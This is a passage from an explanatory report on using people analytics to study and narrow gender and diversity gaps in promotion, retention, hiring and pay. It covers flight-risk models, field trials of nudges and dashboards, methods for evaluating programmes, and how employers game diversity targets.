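A model trained to predict promotion would rank people in the second row far above those in the first, because the company promoted them far more often. This would hurt women more than men, since 16% of women and 12% of men were in the first row's box. Removing sex from the data would not change this ranking.

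A model trained to predict the next year's performance would rank the first row above the second. Potential ratings would add little to its predictions of how well top performers will do. That should help women, but most of these people stayed in the same job, and a model that predicts who will remain a good department manager may not identify good store managers. Performance in the higher job is a better outcome to train on, but the data exist only for people the company promoted. An employer could collect more by temporarily putting other staff in charge.

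Benson and colleagues simulated two changes to the company's promotion policy. In the first, the company ignored both sex and potential ratings. The promotion gap fell by 65%, from 1.7 to 0.6 percentage points, but the people selected later performed slightly worse, because the ratings contain some useful information. In the second, the company raised the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings by one step. This eliminated the gap and improved later performance. However, adjusting ratings by sex treats men and women with identical ratings differently, which is legally risky. Managers could also cancel out the adjustment by rating women lower.

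These results are calculated from past records, as are those from the Veterans Administration model that selected staff for a hypothetical course. Neither exercise shows whether managers would follow a model's recommendations on promotion, or how the people selected would do.

### Considering everyone by default

If the gap opens because fewer women apply, the employer can consider every eligible employee for promotion unless they opt out. He, Kang and Lacetera (2021), in *Opt-out choice framing attenuates gender differences in the decision to compete*, tested this idea by randomly varying whether 482 students and 477 freelancers had to opt in to a competition or opt out of it. The students did sums and chose between a fixed rate per answer and a tournament in which only the best of four was paid. The freelancers, hired through Upwork, chose between a standard data-entry task and competing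 for a better-paid one.

Bohnet, Chai and colleagues, in *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, tested encouragement instead. They studied 1,386 people who had reached the final round for a senior job with an Australian public employer and been rejected. Some received an email saying they had done well and should apply again. Others received the email and a phone call about suitable vacancies, in which women were told that the organisation wanted more women in senior roles. The rest heard nothing further.

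| Trial | Outcome | Women, usual process | Men, usual process | Women, changed process | Men, changed process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, opt-out | Competed | 46.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Freelancers, opt-out | Competed | 57.3% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Rejected finalists, email | Reapplied within six months | 41.0% | 59.5% | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Rejected finalists, email and call | Reapplied within six months | 41.0% | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.1% |

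The opt-out default had a large effect on female students, and a second laboratory experiment gave similar results. The evidence from freelancers is less certain. The gap fell from about 15 points to five, but if half of the freelancers saw each version, a change that large could easily occur by chance. Freelancers who competed and lost also got no further work from the client, a risk that few employees run when they apply for promotion.

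In the Australian trial, the email narrowed the gap mainly because fewer men applied again. Women's rate rose by only four points, which was not statistically significant. An employer that tracked only the gap would have counted this as a success. The phone call raised women's applications, but it combined practical help with a message that men didn't receive, so the trial can't show which mattered.

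Both trials measured who applied, not who was promoted. More applications will not help women much if managers keep underrating their potential. In a related experiment described by VoxEU, the opt-out default did not change how willing evaluators were to promote a woman. Company accounts are even weaker evidence. The Chartered Management Institute says Google's emails encouraged women to nominate themselves, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

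The British government now recommends considering eligible employees for promotion by default, unless they opt out. Its guidance, *Automatically consider eligible employees for promotion* (2026), notes that this action has less high-quality evidence behind it than others. It is one of 18 listed actions, and employers with at least 250 staff must choose at least two of them if they publish a voluntary action plan on their gender pay gap. The guidance advises employers to apply the same criteria to everyone, promise that opting out has no consequences, and give candidates time to prepare during working hours. It also says that those making the selection should not know who was entered automatically.

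### Measuring who stays

Counting how many men and women have left can mislead if one group joined more recently. For example, a company might have hired 100 men, all at least two years ago. In their first year 20 left, and in their second year 16 of the remaining 80 left. The company also hired 100 women, and 20 left in their first year. Of the remaining 80, 30 joined only a year ago, so only 50 joined early enough to have a second year. Ten of those 50 left during it. In total 36 men and 30 women have left, so women seem more likely to stay, but both groups left at the same rate of 20% a year.

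A survival curve corrects for this by using, at each point, only the people whose records reach that far. The share still employed after two years is:

- Men: (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 16/80) = 0.64
- Women: (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 0.64

The two groups stay for equally long. The method assumes that the 30 recent recruits will behave like the women who joined earlier, which may be wrong if working conditions have changed. The employer should also draw separate curves for resignations and dismissals, because they have different causes.

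### What happens to people with a high flight-risk score

An attrition model estimates each person's chance of leaving, often called a flight-risk score. A common type is logistic regression. An invented example is:

chance of leaving within a year = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = −2.2 + 0.9 × (1 if passed over for promotion, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × (years of service)

For someone with two years' service, x is −2.4 and the chance of leaving is 8%. If the company has just passed her over for promotion, x is −1.5 and the chance is 18%.

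Her manager could respond by discussing which post she might get next and what training she needs for it, or he could give the training to someone who seems more likely to stay. Losing that training would make her less likely to win the next promotion, which would raise her score again. If the company passes over women more often than men, women will have higher scores even though the formula doesn't include sex.

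At the retail chain, a high flight risk seems to have helped employees advance. Managers rated each employee's risk of leaving, and the ratings were somewhat predictive. Within a year, 20.5% of those rated low, 24.9% of those rated moderate and 34.7% of those rated high had left. Employees rated high risk later received higher potential ratings and more promotions than others with the same performance and potential, but they did not perform better. Under male managers, their annual promotion rate was about four percentage points higher than that of low-risk employees, compared with an average rate of about 11%.

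Benson and colleagues suggest that managers used potential ratings partly to keep people who might otherwise leave. This favoured men, whom managers rated as more likely to leave. The managers had reason to think so, because being passed over for promotion raised men's chance of leaving by 32% of the normal rate, compared with 12% for women. Risk ratings explained only about 12–14% of the gap between men's and women's potential ratings. But an employer that gives promotion panels a flight-risk score may still penalise loyal staff, and should keep promotion and retention decisions separate.

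### Predicting who leaves and changing their minds

Even an accurate score for the risk of leaving doesn't show what would persuade someone to stay. For example, 100 employees might each have a 60% chance of leaving, mostly because their families are moving away, and another 100 might each have a 30% chance, mostly because they see no prospect of promotion. A development programme might cut the first figure to 58% and the second to 15%, keeping two people in the first group and 15 in the second. An employer that offered the programme to the employees with the highest scores would therefore keep fewer people than if it had offered it to the second group.

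The weights in the formula also don't show why people leave. People who have been passed over may leave more often because they are disappointed, or because they get on badly with a manager who also blocked their promotion. Training would do little about a bad relationship with a manager. To learn whether training helps, the employer has to compare similar people who were and were not offered it.

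The evidence from the retail chain doesn't test attrition software, because managers rated the risks themselves and the responses were not randomly assigned. The trials with freelancers and rejected finalists did not involve predictions of who would leave. A vendor's report that resignations fell after a client bought its model doesn't show that the model caused the drop, since resignations also fall when jobs elsewhere become scarce. Employers should treat the claim that attrition analytics narrows differences between groups as untested unless the vendor can show results against a comparison group.

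### What employees are willing to report

Promotion and retention reviews need data that some people prefer not to give. In the Australian trial, 228 of the original 1,614 finalists did not state their gender, so the researchers had to exclude them. Castilla notes in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that people who have experienced unfair treatment at work may be reluctant to share such information. He advises employers to explain beforehand why they want the data and how they will use and report it. Monitoring can add to distrust. McCartney and Fu found that 19% of the articles they reviewed raised ethical or privacy concerns. One concern was that some employees see the passive collection of data about their contacts as an invasion of privacy.

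Nondisclosure biases survey results when employees who don't disclose would answer differently from those who do. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 disabled employees plan to leave. If half of those 30 disclose their disability in a staff survey, but 80% of the other 70 do, then 15 of the 71 who disclose plan to leave, and the survey will show 21% instead of 30%.

Privacy is a particular concern for small groups, because a published average can reveal one person's answer. If a team's report shows that two of its five disabled members plan to leave, and the next shows three of six after one person joins, colleagues can guess what the newcomer said. Hiding results for groups smaller than five would not prevent this. Hiding a single figure does not help either if readers can work it out by subtracting the others from the total.

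An employer can reduce the risk by combining data from several years or departments, though this may hide differences between jobs, as pooling does in hiring. It can also have someone outside the management chain hold the answers. Above all, it should keep confidential survey answers out of individual flight-risk scores, because employees will stop answering honestly if they learn that doing so could lose them a training place.

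## Finding out whether a programme worked

A programme has worked if the results are better than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the employer needs a comparison to estimate it. Suppose a company makes 400 hires a year. It hires 120 women (30%) in the year before it introduces an analytics programme and 140 (35%) in the year after. The programme may have caused all, some or none of the increase.

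### Why the figures can improve anyway

In a before-and-after comparison, changes that were also happening at other employers are attributed to the programme. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. White women's share of management jobs in the average workplace rose from 16% to 26%, or about three percentage points a decade. An employer that introduced almost any programme in those years could have pointed to progress afterwards.

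The company can subtract the general trend if it has similar offices without the programme. If women's share of hires in those offices rose from 30% to 33%, the estimated effect of the programme is two percentage points instead of five. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that, without the programme, women's share would have changed by the same amount in both sets of offices.

The applicants may also have changed. If women's share of applicants rose from 30% to 35%, perhaps because a competitor laid off staff, the company would hire 35% women without changing how it selects people.

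Employers often launch programmes after a year of alarming figures, and the next year's figures tend to be closer to normal anyway. Suppose ten departments each make 50 hires a year, and each has a 30% chance of filling any post with a woman. By luck alone, the worst department will typically end the year with about 20% women among its hires. If the company runs its programme there, the figure should return to about 30% the next year even if the programme does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

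Other errors come from inside the company:

- **Simultaneous reforms.** A company that buys a dashboard may also rewrite its job advertisements and appoint a new head of HR in the same year. The hiring figures can't show which change mattered.
- **Reclassified jobs.** Suppose 30 of a company's 100 managers are women, and all the managers earn €100,000. The company gives 20 female coordinators on €60,000 the title of manager. Women's share of managers rises from 30% to 42%, although nobody's work or pay has changed.
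- **Gains lost at the next stage.** If women's share of interviews rises from 30% to 40% but managers make offers to the same people as before, women's share of hires stays at 30%.

### Choosing what to randomise

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because the general trend, the applicants and luck then affect both groups alike on average. An employer can randomise at several levels. Each has a typical source of contamination, where the programme also affects the comparison group.

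| What the employer randomises | Suitable for | Main source of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A tool that scores each application | Applicants in both groups compete for the same posts |
| Managers | Prompts, dashboards and training | Managers talk to each other or share a recruiter |
| Offices | Changes to a whole hiring process | Staff and candidates move between offices |
| Start dates | A programme that every office will eventually get | Offices still waiting change early or postpone hiring |

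Competition between applicants can make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose women in each half of the applicant pool would normally win four posts. The programme helps women in one half win six, but one of the two extra posts would otherwise have gone to a woman in the other half, where women now win only three. The difference between the halves is three posts, but women overall have gained only one.

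Choosing at random which offices get the programme reduces this problem, but few companies have many offices. If each group has five offices, one of them closing a department could change the result.

Introducing the programme in some offices before others is often easier to get approved, because no office misses out permanently. The employer should draw the order by lottery and compare offices that have started only with offices that have not. Using early starters as the comparison for later ones can give the wrong answer. Suppose the programme adds two points to women's share of hires in an office's first year and six in its second. Between 2025 and 2026, the share rises by four points in an office that started in 2025 and by two in one that started in 2026. The programme then appears to have lowered the share in the second office by two points, although it raised the share in both.

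The employer should also count everyone in the group the lottery put them in, including managers who ignored the programme. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. Managers who open a dashboard may already care more about fair hiring than those who don't, so comparing only the people who opened it brings back the bias that the lottery removed.

### How many hires a trial needs

Suppose the company wants a trial that can detect a rise from 30% to 35% in women's share of hires. It tests at the usual 5% level and wants 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real rise of that size four times out of five. The number of hires needed in each group is:

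n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.35, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 hires in each group. At 400 hires a year, the company would need almost seven years to fill both groups.

A trial that randomises managers needs even more hires, because hires by the same manager tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of hires per manager and ρ measures how similar those hires are. With ten hires per manager and a ρ of 0.05, each group needs about 1,990 hires.

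A one-year trial with 200 hires in each group would detect a real five-point rise only about 19% of the time. It would also exaggerate any rise it did detect, because a difference has to reach about nine points to be significant in a trial that small. Small companies' success stories are therefore likely to overstate the benefit even when the programme works.

A small employer can pool trial data with other employers or measure an earlier stage, such as interviews, where there are more decisions. Interviews are a weaker test, since gains there may not lead to hires. An employer that does neither should report that the result is inconclusive.

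### Making someone responsible

The longest-running evidence on diversity programmes is observational. Kalev and colleagues linked the workforce reports that employers file with the EEOC to a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, removing changes common to all workplaces in a given year and adjusting for factors such as size, lawsuits and the local labour market.

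The table gives each group's share of management jobs when employers adopted the programme, followed by the estimated share with the programme in place. A dagger marks statistically significant effects.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2%† | 1.4% → 1.8%† | 2.0% → 2.2%† | 63.0% → 61.1%† |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1%† | 1.4% → 1.6%† | 2.1% → 2.4%† | 72.4% → 71.3% |
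| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2%† | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5%† | 78.3% → 76.9%† |
| Mentoring | 21.6% → 21.5% | 1.7% → 2.1%† | 2.1% → 2.2% | 69.0% → 68.8% |
| Networking | 19.3% → 20.6%† | 1.4% → 1.4% | 2.0% → 1.8%† | 70.2% → 68.4%† |
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6%† | 2.2% → 2.3% | 68.7% → 67.9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8%† | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2%† | 72.0% → 72.6% |

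The programmes in the first three rows, which make a person or group responsible for progress, had the most consistent effects. The effects on Black managers are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of managers by almost 30%, which is one more Black woman for every 250 managers. Training, mentoring and the other programmes generally worked better in workplaces where someone was responsible for results.

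Employers that set up a committee may differ from those that don't. Kalev and colleagues repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted each programme at some point, and got similar results. But a new chief executive might appoint a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the method can't separate the committee's effect from the chief executive's. It also compares later adopters partly with earlier ones, which can distort the estimates if effects grow over time. Employers classified their own jobs, so some of the new managers may have changed only their job title.

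*Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) applied the same approach to 816 workplaces and a wider range of practices. Recruitment programmes aimed at women raised white women's share of managers from 22.0% to 24.3% in the average workplace, and also helped most minority groups. Compulsory tests for management jobs reduced the odds of a manager being a Black man by about 10% and the odds of a manager being a Black woman by about 9%. Most groups' representation in management also fell after workplaces introduced grievance procedures for discrimination complaints.

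Dobbin and colleagues argue that managers resist rules that limit their discretion, for example by giving tests selectively or ignoring the scores. But they did not observe managers' motives, and a test on which Black candidates score lower would have the same effect even if every manager applied it faithfully.

Oversight by a diversity manager or a federal regulator made tests, ratings and similar rules less harmful to diversity and occasionally beneficial. Across 80 combinations of practice, type of oversight and group, diversity improved significantly in 27 and worsened in three. Chance alone would produce about four significant results.

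Neither study covers algorithms, and the data end in 2002, but both studies suggest that an employer that buys analytics should also appoint someone to act on the results. Reminding managers of their accountability may not be enough, since the 2026 experiment with 3,266 managers found no evidence that such a reminder narrowed racial gaps in ratings.

### A video sent just before shortlisting

*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, *Science*, January 2025) describes a test of training at a global telecommunications and engineering company, which randomly divided its roughly 7,500 managers into three groups. When applications for a vacancy were ready to review, one group received a link to a seven-minute video in which two senior executives asked managers to assess skills broadly and consider what perspectives their team lacked. The video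 also said that the company wanted to reflect the diversity of society. The second group received a similar video about building effective teams that did not mention diversity, and the third received nothing.

The main analysis covers 10,433 vacancies from the second half of 2022 and includes managers who never watched the video. Compared with no video, the diversity video had these effects:

- The chance that a shortlist included a woman rose by 3.0 percentage points, from about 25%.
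- The chance that the manager hired a woman did not change significantly (p = 0.10).
- The chance that the manager hired someone from outside the country where the job was based rose by 2.1 points, from about 10%.

The result for foreign nationals is less secure than the result for shortlisting women. The researchers had planned to study race and ethnicity, but the company could supply only nationality, so they had not registered this analysis in advance. They also had to leave out the 39% of vacancies where the nationality of the person hired was unknown.

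The two videos' effects did not differ significantly for most outcomes, so the trial can't show whether mentioning diversity mattered. The effects were much stronger in the company's home country, where managers who received the diversity video were 32% more likely to hire a woman. Managers may simply have done what senior executives asked. The share of vacancies filled was the same in all groups, so the extra foreign recruits largely took places that would have gone to nationals. The researchers had no data on how well the new recruits performed or how long they stayed. In the United States, using a video to ask managers to look for candidates from an underrepresented background could be used as evidence of disparate treatment.

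### Showing managers their own record

Many analytics products include a dashboard that shows managers whom they have hired. *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?*, a draft paper by Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard, describes the closest thing to a trial of one, in a technology division of a Fortune 100 company. While managers were filling a vacancy, they received emails with a link to a private page. The control group's page gave a general fact about the company. The other pages showed the percentage of women and of non-white people among the manager's past hires and promotions. Some managers saw only these figures, some also saw figures for their peers, and some saw both sets with a note that their own boss could see them.

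In the control group, non-white interviewees were 2.9 percentage points less likely than white ones to receive an offer, while women were 1.9 points more likely than men. When the people making hiring decisions saw their own record next to their peers', non-white candidates' chance of an offer rose by 2.3 points and women's fell by 2.4 points, but the fall was only marginally significant. The dashboard therefore narrowed non-white candidates' disadvantage and removed women's advantage, even though both groups were underrepresented. With the note about the boss, women's chance of being hired fell by 3.2 points.

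These estimates are fragile. Only 129 of the 478 managers with a vacancy opened the link, and among them none of the dashboards had a significant effect. The significant results appeared after the researchers added control-group managers who had not opened the link, so they were comparing people who chose to look with a group that included many who didn't. Flory and colleagues found no significant difference between control managers who opened the link and those who didn't, but the samples were small. The company had also chosen the peers so that their figures looked more diverse than the true average.

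The trial is relevant to Andrea Lucas's argument that demographic reports may encourage employers to discriminate. If the effects are real, managers respond to the numbers. They might have corrected a bias, or started to favour whichever group was underrepresented in their record. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it did not compare candidates' qualifications.

### Changing the starting point for pay rises

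A more successful trial changed managers' budgets for raises. *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases* (Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka, 2023) studied 623 managers and 8,951 employees at a multinational technology company. Managers normally received enough money to give everyone the same percentage raise, and could divide it as they wished. Under this system, women's raises were about 12% smaller than those of comparable men in the same job and at the same point in the pay range.

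The company randomly gave most managers a new budget based on this formula for each employee:

budgeted raise = k(1 − p²)

Here k is a fixed sum for the job and country, and p is the employee's position in the pay range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If k is €3,000, someone at the bottom brings in €3,000, someone halfway up brings in €2,250, and someone at the top brings in nothing. The formula does not include sex, and the company spent no more in total.

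Some managers saw only their new budget, some also saw a suggested range for each employee's raise, and some saw an exact figure. All of them could still set the raises themselves. The gender gap in raises became small and statistically insignificant in all three groups, and it disappeared in the group that saw an exact figure. High performers still received larger raises, and men's raises did not fall significantly. The researchers also checked final salaries, in case managers had used their separate promotion budget to undo the change.

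Managers who saw only the new budget were less satisfied with the process, apparently because some had lost money to other teams. The comparison group had only 72 managers, and the trial covered a single pay review, but it is still stronger evidence than the dashboard trial. The researchers compared all managers by the group the lottery had assigned them to, and the company changed the amount managers had to spend, so the effect did not depend on a manager opening a link.

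### Prompts that failed or backfired

Other attempts to influence managers and staff had weaker results. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment in which training shifted some attitudes but did little to change behaviour. *What We Learned By Failing to Make Work Better for Female Staff*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes a trial with more than 3,500 police managers. Those who imagined the life of a pregnant officer and wrote down ways to support female staff then did slightly worse than other managers in hypothetical scenarios about supporting women.

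Reassuring managers that a system is fair may make them less careful. Quartz describes an experiment with 445 people in which Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard told some participants that a company paid purely on merit. Those participants gave larger bonuses to men than to women who did the same work. An employer that advertises its pay software as objective could have the same problem, although the experiment did not test software.

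Withholding information doesn't necessarily help. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational where a disruption left managers unable to see employees' self-ratings. Gaps by sex and race stayed the same, because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead.

### Announcing a goal to applicants

Public targets can change who applies. *Advertising Measurable Hiring Goals Attracts a More Diverse Pipeline* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025) describes a field experiment in which almost 5,600 people considered applying for part-time research jobs in 117 US cities. Half saw only a general statement about diversity. The other half also read that the employer aimed to hire at least one woman or member of a racial minority for each white man it hired. The numerical goal raised the application rate by 5% overall, by 10% among white women and by 3% among racial and ethnic minorities.

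Chicago Booth Review gives no separate figure for white men, who could reasonably conclude that the goal reduced their chances. In follow-up studies, minority participants expected to feel less welcome at companies that stated their goal as a ratio. Such a ratio also carries obvious legal risk in the United States. *Aversion to Publicly Sharing Quantified Diversity Goals in Organizational Communications* (Smith, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found numerical goals on the websites of only 16% of Fortune 100 companies.

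Showing applicants the make-up of the current workforce has less certain effects. *Do Jobseekers Value Diversity Information?* reports that adding diversity scores to job recommendation emails increased clicks on companies with higher scores. But Nichols, Axt and colleagues (2023), in *A field study of the impacts of workplace diversity*, varied how diverse a company looked to potential applicants and found little evidence that this affected who applied or how good they were. The two results are compatible, because clicking takes much less effort than applying.

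### How employers game a target

Managers under pressure to meet a target may change the number without changing anything else. Wells Fargo required diverse shortlists for many well-paid jobs. According to Fortune (2022), current and former employees told the New York Times that supervisors had instructed them to interview Black and female candidates for jobs already promised to someone else. Shareholders sued, and in October 2025 the bank agreed to pay $85 million to settle claims that it had misled investors about its hiring practices (Bloomberg Law, *Wells Fargo, Investors Reach $85 Million Deal in Hiring Row*, 2025).

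The bank denied the claims, according to TheGrio's *Wells Fargo to settle lawsuit alleging they held fake interviews* (2025), and a settlement doesn't prove them. In 2022 the bank defended its policy by saying "we can see meaningful results in our hiring data since 2020". That before-and-after comparison would be consistent with real progress in some departments and sham interviews in others. The bank dropped the shortlist requirement for senior US jobs in February 2025, citing the "current environment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Scraps Diversity Policy for Senior-Level Recruitment* (2025).

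A second measure can often expose gaming:

| Target | How to meet it without real progress | Measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Women on every shortlist | Interview women for posts that are already filled | Offers per interview, by group |
| Women's share of hires | Hire women who soon leave | Share still employed after a year |
| Women's share of managers | Give junior staff a manager's title | Pay and number of people managed |
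| Equal selection rates | Select some people almost at random | Later performance of those selected |
| A smaller pay gap | Outsource low-paid jobs that women mostly do | Jobs and pay for each group, including outsourced staff |

Retention and pay are useful checks on hiring and promotion figures. A company that hires 100 women and keeps 80 of them for a year has made more progress than one that hires 120 and keeps 72. In the earlier example of the retitled coordinators, women's share of managers rose by 12 points, but female managers' average pay fell from €100,000 to €84,000. Later performance is a weaker check if it is measured by managers' ratings.

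Shares can also mislead when the totals change. If a company hires 40 women and 60 men one year and 40 women and 40 men the next, women's share rises from 40% to 50% although the number of women hired stays the same. The opposite happened in a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2021) covering 784 hiring managers and 1,052 vacancies. Encouraging staff to refer women doubled the number of women referred, and more women applied and received offers. But more men did too, so women's share of offers did not change significantly. Whether this is a success depends on whether the employer wanted to hire more women or to raise their share of hires. An employer should therefore publish numbers for every group, including those the programme did not target.

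### A minimum standard for claims of success

An employer or vendor that says a programme worked should report at least the following:

1. What changed, on what date and for which jobs, along with any other reforms introduced at about the same time.
2. The main outcome, with evidence that the employer chose it before seeing the results, and every other outcome it tested.
3. The comparison group, how the employer chose it, and what happened to everyone assigned to each group.
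4. The number of applicants, interviews, offers and hires in each group and job, before and after, with the amount of missing data.
5. The effect in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.
6. Any changes to job titles, grades or the definition of an applicant.
7. Retention, pay and later performance, once enough time has passed to measure them.
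8. The results for people outside the targeted groups.
9. Who carried out and paid for the evaluation, and whether the company could block publication.

Ericsson says that an experiment with short videos from its executives produced "a 13% increase in women hires". The description closely matches the trial by Arslan and colleagues, who do not name the company. If it is the same trial, Ericsson left out that the effect on hiring women was not statistically significant. It also gives a relative increase without the starting level, which can make a small change sound large. In the *Science* paper, for example, a 41% rise in the chance of hiring a foreign woman was a rise of 1.2 percentage points.

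The company in the opening example could truthfully announce that women's share of its hires rose by five percentage points after the programme began. Under this standard, it would also have to report the three-point rise in its other offices. If those offices also made 400 hires a year, the programme's estimated effect would be two points, with a confidence interval from about −7 to +11.
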